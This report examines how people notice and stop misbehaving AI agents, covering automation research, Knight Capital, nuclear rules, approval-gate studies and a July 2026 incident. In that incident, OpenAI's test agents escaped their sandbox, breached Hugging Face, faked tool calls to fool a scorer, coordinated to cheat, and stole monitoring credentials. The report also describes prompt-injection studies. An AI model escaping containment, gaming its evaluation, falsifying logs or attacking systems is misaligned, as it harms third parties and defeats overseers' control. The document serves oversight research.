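The main irony in "Ironies of Automation" is that automation removes the easy parts of a job and leaves people with the hard parts, while also taking away the practice they need to do them. An experienced operator adjusts an industrial plant with a few smooth actions, but loses that skill after months of only monitoring. Knowledge of how the plant works fades too, because people remember best what they use often. When something goes wrong, a person who is out of practice has to deal with a plant that is behaving abnormally, which takes more skill than usual.

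People also need time to understand the situation. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act sooner has very little information to go on. The six minutes that the shop allows for assessment could be far too short for an operator who wakes to an alert at three in the morning and hasn't looked at the customer database for a month.

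An operator can't check a fast computer's decisions one by one either. Bainbridge argues that if a computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable overall. The operator of the shop's agent can't examine hundreds of merges a minute, but could notice that the number of customers has dropped by a third since breakfast.

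Bainbridge's advice on shutting down a plant depends on the time available. If a shutdown is simple and cheap, it should happen automatically. People can do it by hand if the process can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. For failures that develop within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

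Bainbridge suggests that operators preserve their skills by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or by practising on a simulator. Training should teach general strategies, because no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. The shop has no real equivalent of the manual skill of steadying a chemical process, but it does have an equivalent of the knowledge. An operator who merges a few duplicates by hand every week, and regularly restores some records from a backup, will understand a strange log entry sooner. Bainbridge remarks that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because people rarely have to intervene in them. She argues from examples and does not measure how much time practice would save.

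### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Trading software can do damage much faster than a car or a chemical plant. On 1 August 2012, a program at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market over about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, described the incident in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight agreed to without admitting or denying the findings.

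Knight had installed new software on its order-routing system, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A setting in the new software happened to activate the function, which no longer detected when it had bought or sold enough. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight eventually lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of faulty trading.

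From 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails that named the old function and described it as disabled. The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it did any harm. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, senior staff noticed a large number of shares building up in one account. They could not quickly tell where the shares came from, because the account collected them from several sources. The monitoring tool generated no automatic alerts and did not display the account's limits. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so some of its figures were wrong.

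Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Technicians looked for the cause while the program kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the market access rule.

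This is the older case that applies most directly to AI agents, because the program acted through software on several machines, its harm grew every minute, and staff could in principle have cut the connection at any time. They lacked an alert that was hard to ignore and a rule for when to act. The case also supports pausing a system before diagnosing the fault, since disconnecting it would have limited the loss even before anyone knew the cause.

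Knight's program repeated the same error, so a simple check that compared orders going out with orders coming in could have caught it. An AI agent may instead cause harm through a series of different actions that each look normal, which makes the harm harder to detect and assess. But an agent keeps a readable log of what it was trying to do, which Knight's staff did not have.

### When nuclear plants may rely on a person

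Nuclear regulators put the burden of proof on whoever wants to rely on a person. In the United Kingdom, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) advises its inspectors that automatic safety systems should keep a plant within safe limits for about 30 minutes without operator action. According to *Early initiation of safety systems*, this period begins when there is an indication that the plant needs protection. Operators may still do something useful during that time.

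In the 1990s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) noticed that more plants were relying on operators to do what automatic systems had done before. *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) warned plant owners against doing this without proper evidence. NRC reviewers look at which actions are necessary, how operators will know to act, what training they have had, and how long they would need to recover from a mistake. The notice quotes an industry standard under which operators may perform a safety action only if a single wrong manipulation would not cause the plant to exceed its design limits.

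At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, operators had to switch the emergency cooling to a different water supply after certain leaks. The owner changed the procedure in 1996 and assumed that operators would have 11.3 minutes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission found too little evidence that this was enough time in the worst case, when a valve failed to close automatically. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, so the tests with operators left out the extra steps it would require. The owner's analysis also ignored mistakes that operators might plausibly make.

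At another plant, Prairie Island, the owner found that an emergency pipe could not supply enough cooling water after an earthquake if the river was low. The owner's solution relied on operators shutting off less important equipment. To allow time for this, it assumed that a canal not built to withstand earthquakes would keep supplying water for at least an hour. The NRC took enforcement action. In effect, the owner had made the response look fast enough by assuming that harm would take longer to occur. A shop that relies on an untested backup makes the same kind of assumption.

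The American Nuclear Society (ANS) publishes the standard for these response times. The 1994 edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, helped designers calculate the minimum time to allow for an operator's action. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how plants validate and track these times. The NRC has criteria for both the feasibility and the reliability of actions that operators take after a fire. The distinction is useful for any operator, because one successful drill shows that a response is feasible but not that people will manage it most of the time.

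The 30-minute figure has no special meaning for AI agents. Engineers can design a reactor's safety systems to work unaided for half an hour, but the shop's database can lose every record in 20 seconds. Nuclear engineers also analyse a limited set of accidents in advance, whereas an agent can go wrong in ways nobody has listed. The shop therefore learns less about future incidents from drills than a nuclear plant's staff learn from a simulator.

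The standard of evidence is still a good model. If the shop wants to rely on a 15-minute response to a leak, it should test the whole sequence, from the first sign of unusual traffic to proof that every copy has stopped. At least one test should happen at night, unannounced, and with the normal stop button disabled, so the operator has to reach the database administrator by phone.

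## Do people catch a dangerous action when they approve or watch an agent's work?

An approval gate gives a slow operator time to respond, but it works only if the operator recognises a dangerous request. Anthropic ran a controlled experiment to measure how often people do, and published the results in August 2026 to explain why it was making auto mode the default in Claude Code.

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

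The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. The other figures in the table were calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
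| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The tester and auto mode both missed 110 commands, about one in ten. Together they would have caught 943, only six more than auto mode alone. Testers refused just 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Some of the missed commands may have looked harmless to any reviewer. The online shop could still have its operator review the commands auto mode allows, but the operator would probably catch few of the dangerous ones.

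The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% of those that appeared early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the testers' decline, but it may not be the only one. Testers who click through quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic does not say how it chose when to show the dangerous command.

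*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues from this kind of fatigue that asking for more approvals can make an agent less safe. A reviewer who has approved 300 harmless actions is likely to approve a malicious one too, while a reviewer who gets only five requests can read them all. A filter might show an operator so few requests that the operator keeps catching dangerous commands at the early rate of 17%. By a rough calculation from Anthropic's figures, that filter would need to show the operator only about 30% of the dangerous commands to match an operator who sees everything and catches 5%. But even at the early rate, people approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so fewer prompts would not be enough on their own.

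A second reviewer would not be enough either. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires, and it suggests an additional human review for consequential actions. But if two reviewers each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch about 25%.

### How far the experiment applies

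Anthropic tested its own product, and the result supported a decision it announced in the same article. It did not report a false-alarm rate for the experiment, which matters because a reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic describes the participants as professional testers in the article's text but as paid developers in its chart, so it is unclear how much programming experience they had.

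The testers also had little to lose. An operator who could destroy the shop's real customer records would probably read more carefully than someone paid to work on a stranger's code. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate for any particular operator. Still, the gap between 800 and six is so wide that these weaknesses are unlikely to reverse the ranking for commands of this kind.

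Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and it was blatant. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would catch a second dangerous command after missing the first, or how they would handle a series of harmless-looking steps that add up to damage.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, agreed that auto mode is better than constant confirmations but noted that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. That share matters more for an agent that works all day. If an agent proposed six dangerous commands, each with an independent 11% chance of passing, at least one would run about 50% of the time. Willison also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting hidden instructions. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which for the shop would mean a read-only login wherever possible.

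### What people say about their own checking

Software practitioners describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

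More than three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do, an operator might stay more attentive to the shop's deletions than to routine commands. But self-reports are weak evidence, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the commands that should have received this scrutiny.

### Approving actions that nobody asked for

People did better in an independent experiment that gave them fewer decisions and plainer descriptions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned tasks, including reading private messages, buying a $25 airport lounge pass and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

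Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the overreaching ones. One of the seven overreaching actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which participants approved 88% of the time, perhaps because they found it helpful. Excluding that call, they blocked 68%. Only a fifth approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling, but a third approved the permanent deletion.

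Several differences could explain why these people did so much better than Anthropic's testers. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants had a reason to stay alert, and they made only 18 decisions each. Each prompt described the consequence in ordinary words and named the data, recipient or amount involved, while a programmer has to work out the consequence of a command. Yan did not vary these features separately, so we can't tell which helped.

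A second group supervised the same day with help from a model, which let eight actions run and referred the other ten to the participant. The model referred all seven actions that went beyond the task, but participants approved 46% of them. A monitor that refers suspicious actions to a person is therefore much less effective than its detection rate suggests. Claude Code's auto mode partly avoids this problem by blocking many actions outright instead of asking.

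The third group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. It blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the assistant was already working. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. Yet people in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so a manager learns little by asking operators whether they feel in charge of an agent.

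### Plans and commands

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents. The contrast suggests that people read plans and decide about them, while many click through permission prompts. But neither figure measures how often people catch a dangerous action, because most prompts are probably for safe commands, and users may reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach.

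People are also more likely to have the knowledge to judge a plan than to judge a single command. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimated that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. The shop's operator is well placed to reject a plan that would merge couples' records, but a test on a copy of the database would show more reliably than the operator could whether a particular command merges the right pairs.

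An agent can run a wrong command even when its plan is sound, and helping to plan may not make people more watchful. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites work by He and colleagues, which found that involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately. The few commands that could do permanent damage therefore still need a separate check.

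Those commands may be rare enough for a person to read. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Operators who had to approve only these would see one call in 125. However, a model classified the calls from limited context. If a filter misclassified a deletion as routine, the operator would never see it, which is another reason to give deletions their own tool.

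The shop's operator probably uses their judgement best by reviewing the plan, approving permanent deletions and leaving routine commands to software. No experiment has compared this arrangement with approving everything, so this conclusion is an inference from how people behave now.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on both the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

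Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the experiment, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference, because users were not randomly assigned to a mode. People who used auto mode before it became the default may have been more experienced, worked on different projects or kept better backups. Some manual-mode sessions may also have run commands under allow-rules, without a person reviewing them at the time.

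The flagging could produce such a gap by itself. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, ten of which involve serious harm, and the safety systems flag all ten. If they flag about 160 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of the flagged sessions involve serious harm. If they flag about 420 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because they react to more minor events there, the share is 2.4%, although the two modes are equally dangerous. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to report how many sessions of each kind it started with and how many it flagged.

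### Watching and interrupting

As people get used to an agent, they tend to stop approving each action and start watching instead. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic counts a turn as lasting from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. It interprets the difference as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may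 also take on harder tasks, which need more input, so the higher rate doesn't show that practice makes people better at noticing trouble.

Most interruptions seem to have little to do with danger. Anthropic used its own model to sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason. These were the most common reasons:

| Why people interrupted the agent | Share | Why the agent stopped to consult the user | Share |
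|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
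| They changed the requirements | 5% | To get approval before an action | 11% |

Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the categories do not separate a user who stops a deletion from one who tells the agent which version of a program to use.

An interruption rate also doesn't show how many turns were going wrong or whether the user interrupted before the harm, which are the two facts that matter most. Suppose an experienced user watches 1,000 turns and interrupts 90 of them, a rate of 9%. If ten of the 1,000 turns were harmful, the rate would be the same whether the user stopped all ten in time, stopped all ten too late or missed every one.

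Many turns may be too short for a person to catch a dangerous action. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so at least half ended before a person who needed a minute could have responded. In that time, the shop's agent could look for duplicates for 15 seconds, delete 12,000 records in 20 seconds and write a summary in ten. Longer turns give a person more time to respond but are harder to watch continuously. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

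*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies the ways interactions with agents fail, lists late intervention as a distinct failure, in which the user can see the problem but has no meaningful opportunity to stop the action before it takes effect. It separately lists the case where the user interrupts but the agent's work continues anyway. Anthropic's rates do not distinguish either case from a successful stop.

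### When the agent asks for help

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. These pauses are valuable because they don't depend on someone watching the screen. But only 11% of the agent's stops were requests for approval or confirmation, and Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

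People are also less involved when the work is more complex. In the sample of customers' tool calls, people had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes counted a person as involved when no one was.

Watching is only one part of overseeing an agent. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found four kinds of oversight work: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it runs and reviewing the result. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% of respondents said they interrupt or redirect agents at work, and 52% said they check the result afterwards.

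Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, studied agents that operate a computer's screen and browser. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), they found that the choice of oversight strategy affected how often users met problematic actions more than it affected users' ability to correct them. For the shop, this favours arrangements that keep the agent away from dangerous actions over those that rely on a person's skill in correcting them.

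### Checking finished work

A person who reviews completed work has no deadline but still misses a lot. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made it fail an automatic check in two others, and had a silent defect that passed the check in the remaining two. Participants were told in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

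In one task, the agent had to calculate a customer's balance from approved, refunded and cancelled charges, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but a programmer who entered a charge and an equal refund would see at once that the balance was not zero.

The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got.

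| Stage of the review | Silent defects that reached it |
|---|---|
| The programmer made at least one check beyond the required one | 65 of 71 |
| A check addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| A check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The programmer recognised the defect | 30 |
| The programmer fixed it | 26 |

Programmers fixed two more defects in other ways. Nearly everyone did some checking, so laziness doesn't explain the misses well. The most common reason for a miss was that the checks were too general to expose the problem, such as asking the agent to review its own code. Logs that recorded only that an operator had opened a file or run a test would make these reviews look adequate.

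Programmers' confidence did not indicate whether they had caught the defect either. In 34 of the 43 tasks with a missed defect, the programmer rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was more informative, as programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not, though some of the extra time probably went on the repair itself.

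Knowledge of programming helped. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. The shop should therefore choose an operator who understands the customer database over one who has only long experience with agents.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task in which the check had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Six people produced those 11 results, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. Performance also rose from 28% in the first half of the study to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their earlier results. Practice may account for some of the gain, but telling operators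 what they missed takes little enough effort for the shop to try.

The tasks were small Python exercises with planted errors, such as a wrong balance in a test, which are less alarming than a command to erase a database. The study measures how well people judge plausible work, which is the harder problem for an operator whose agent makes subtle mistakes.

### Better displays and false confidence

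Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, looked for ways to make such reviews easier. They ran three studies with 12 participants each, using an agent that browses the web and shows its plan, its actions and screenshots. In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once, including working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed answers to that task were wrong. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only half of those participants noticed.

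The researchers then compared different summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the tasks also differed between the designs. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A log that describes each step of a merge in sensible language could reassure the shop's operator in the same way.

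In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new display they had built around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people who had used the old display. The study had only 12 participants, so a modest gain in accuracy could have gone undetected. Even so, the results are a reason not to judge a dashboard by how quickly or confidently people use it.

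### Agents that an attacker has compromised

People rarely notice when an attacker has compromised their agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants complete realistic tasks with compromised agents. In one task, a hidden note in a CV changed the agent's ranking of job candidates. In another, a malicious email made the agent send out private information and delete the evidence. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual.

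Of the people who saw a general warning at the start, 8.6% reported that something was wrong or that they were unsure. A reminder beside every answer raised the figure to 20%. An alert that interrupted the work when the agent produced suspicious output raised it to 25%, so three-quarters of that group still reported nothing. The paper gives two different sets of sizes for these three groups, so the exact differences may not be reliable.

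Technical expertise did not help here. With the general warning, 6.8% of participants with advanced technical skills noticed a problem, compared with 9.6% of the others. Li and colleagues suggest that experts judged the quality of the agent's output and took the process behind it for granted. This seems to conflict with the advantage that advanced programmers had in *Looks Fine to Me*, but the tasks differed. Knowing Python helps a person find a mistake in a Python function much more than it helps them discover that somebody has tampered with a document the agent read.

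Two earlier studies of agents that operate websites had different results. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) used sites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised the agent. They also focused on the agent's chosen path and paid less attention to the rest of the page. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025), people watched agents perform tasks that contained privacy and security attacks, and were just as willing to delegate such tasks afterwards. The researchers thought some participants may not have realised there had been an attack.

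Li and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt the work and make the suspicious item easy to verify. For the shop's deletions, the approval request could show both customers' full names and latest orders side by side, taken directly from the database instead of the agent's summary. An operator who sees "Anna" next to "Peter" can tell without special vigilance that the records belong to different people.

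## How long did it take to notice and stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face?

Experiments like these test one person for a few hours at most. In July 2026, a whole company had to notice and stop agents that OpenAI was testing after they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The first breach was on 11 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to act came about eight days later. An OpenAI team had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks before the breach.

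The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other, but it let them install software from Artifactory, a package service on its own network. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents turned this service into a message board and a route to the internet. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and eventually looked on Hugging Face.

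The table breaks down the delay by response stage. Detection includes the alert, interpretation means assessment, and execution includes the time it takes the stop to reach every agent. All times are in UTC.

| Period | Warning | What people did | Main cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| From about 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent use the message board and reach the internet | OpenAI describes no attempt to stop the agents | Interpretation |
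| 27 June to 4 July | A monitoring tool detects scanning inside the research network | On-call staff trace it to the test and advise that the run need not stop | Decision |
| 5 to 7 July | An alert follows the failure of the package service | Staff rebuild the service, and the tests resume | Interpretation |
| 11 to 19 July | OpenAI receives no alert, but Hugging Face announces an intrusion on 16 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out of its own systems on 13 July | Detection |
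| 19 July, 12:03 to 17:37 | A monitoring tool detects unusual use of credentials | Responders investigate, then begin to stop the runs | Probably interpretation |
| 19 to 29 July | Staff keep finding accounts and model copies | They shut these down one after another | Execution |

### Warnings before the breach

Some OpenAI employees were worried before any of these signs appeared. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times article about two who had emailed executives to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed.

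On 26 May, 46 days before the breach, agents reached the internet through the package service. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. Detection was therefore quick, but the people who could have stopped the tests either did not hear about it or did not see why it mattered.

The alert of 27 June was for a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for services that respond. Responders correctly traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents had gained administrator rights over the package service the evening before the alert, and kept using those rights until 4 July.

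OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. Staff may have expected a hacking test to produce signs of hacking. But a paused test can be restarted, so pausing would have been worthwhile even if they thought serious trouble was unlikely. This judgment is easier to make in hindsight, and OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. A better alarm would have made no difference on 27 June, because the company failed to act on the warning it had.

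The agents prompted the next response by overloading the package service, which failed late on 4 July. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 the next day and found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version online at 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident.

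However, they repaired the service without dealing with the agents' behaviour. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Yet one team had seen it in May, and the responders of 27 June had also identified it. The rebuild erased the board as a side effect.

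Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The earliest runs that outside investigators later examined began at about 21:00 that day. By 00:06, after about three hours of testing, agents had got past the repair and reached the internet again. By 16:01 on 8 July, agents were leaving each other messages in the rebuilt service.

Stopping the run in June might not have been enough either, because ending a run does not remove what a model has learned. OpenAI had trained the main model while the message board and the route to the internet were available, and training had sometimes rewarded agents for using such improvised channels. To prevent a repeat, staff would have had to cut off that model's access to shared services, or retrain it, before approving a restart.

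OpenAI now writes that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", although its technical report, published the same day, says only that they could have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* adds that the company first understood the breach mainly as a security issue. That helps explain the July repair, since a security team looks for vulnerabilities and closes them. Someone also had to ask why the agents kept looking for vulnerabilities.

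### What the agents did before the next alert

At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, agents got a Hugging Face server to disclose some of its credentials. At 16:07 they ran their first command on the company's systems. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of servers), so someone who checked the systems once a day could have missed the whole escalation.

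The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for its databases, internal network and staff messaging platform.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of how so many agents became involved. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending each other over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 already active on the board when it began. They seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat on it.

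Some agents hesitated, but they looked to each other for permission. One agent paused because it reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. This escalation failed because the question never reached a person. A few agents refused to take part, but none of the published accounts describes one alerting OpenAI's staff.

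The largest interruption of the attack may have been an accident. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment. By early that day, the eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the most important coordinators had all stopped. METR does not know why, but thinks some outside process probably ended the runs. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. If the coordinators had kept running, Hugging Face might have faced a much larger attack.

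Anyone watching live would also have struggled to interpret the agents' activity because there was so much of it. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), which is more than an on-call engineer could have read during the night. The investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of model time to analyse the transcripts and depended heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making several errors and expect that they missed others.

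The engineer also could not have trusted every line of the record. In at least 96 transcripts, METR found tool calls that an agent had faked, so that the record showed one command while a different one ran. The cases were small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two mean different logs.

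### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face took about two and a half days to end the intrusion. Its timeline, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions. The last was at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, just under 58 hours after the first disclosure of credentials.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with the detection. A language model separated real signals from everyday noise in security data, and several of those signals together revealed the intrusion. The company does not say when the first signal appeared, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 58 hours went on detection and how much on the response. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed the company.

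Hugging Face also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually take days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. A deployer that plans to investigate incidents with AI should test beforehand whether its chosen model will analyse such logs.

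Hugging Face could stop the agents only on its own systems. It revoked credentials and asked Modal, a cloud company, to close off a customer's application that the agents were using as a base. The agents ran at OpenAI, and only OpenAI could halt them.

### Six more days at OpenAI

On the morning of 13 July, agents stole a key from OpenAI's package service and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI's list of key events has no entries between then and the alert of 19 July, although the company says agents were targeting its internal networks throughout that period.

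On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had attacked it, and said that it did not know which model was involved. OpenAI, which did not yet suspect its own agents, contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its data was affected.

OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. OpenAI discovered its part in the attack on 20 July, when it learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up OpenAI's package service.

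OpenAI's monitoring never detected the breach, so the eight days do not measure how long detection took. The alert of 19 July concerned a later attack on OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had not attacked those systems, OpenAI might have learned of the breach only when Hugging Face traced it back to OpenAI. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

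### Five and a half hours on 19 July

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03, and responders began to stop the runs at 17:37. The agents kept working in the meantime.

| Time | Time since the alert | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| 14:43 | 2 hours 40 minutes | Read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a cloud storage service |
| 15:59 | 3 hours 56 minutes | Took full control of a machine outside their container |
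| 16:48 | 4 hours 45 minutes | Created an administrator account on the package service |
| 16:50 to 17:00 | Nearly 5 hours | Replaced parts of the system that ran the test |
| 17:34 | 5 hours 31 minutes | Solved the task that OpenAI had set |

The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. A response within two and a half hours would have protected them, but four hours would have been too late. Three minutes before the shutdown began, the agents solved the task OpenAI had given them, so they had not needed most of this access to do it.

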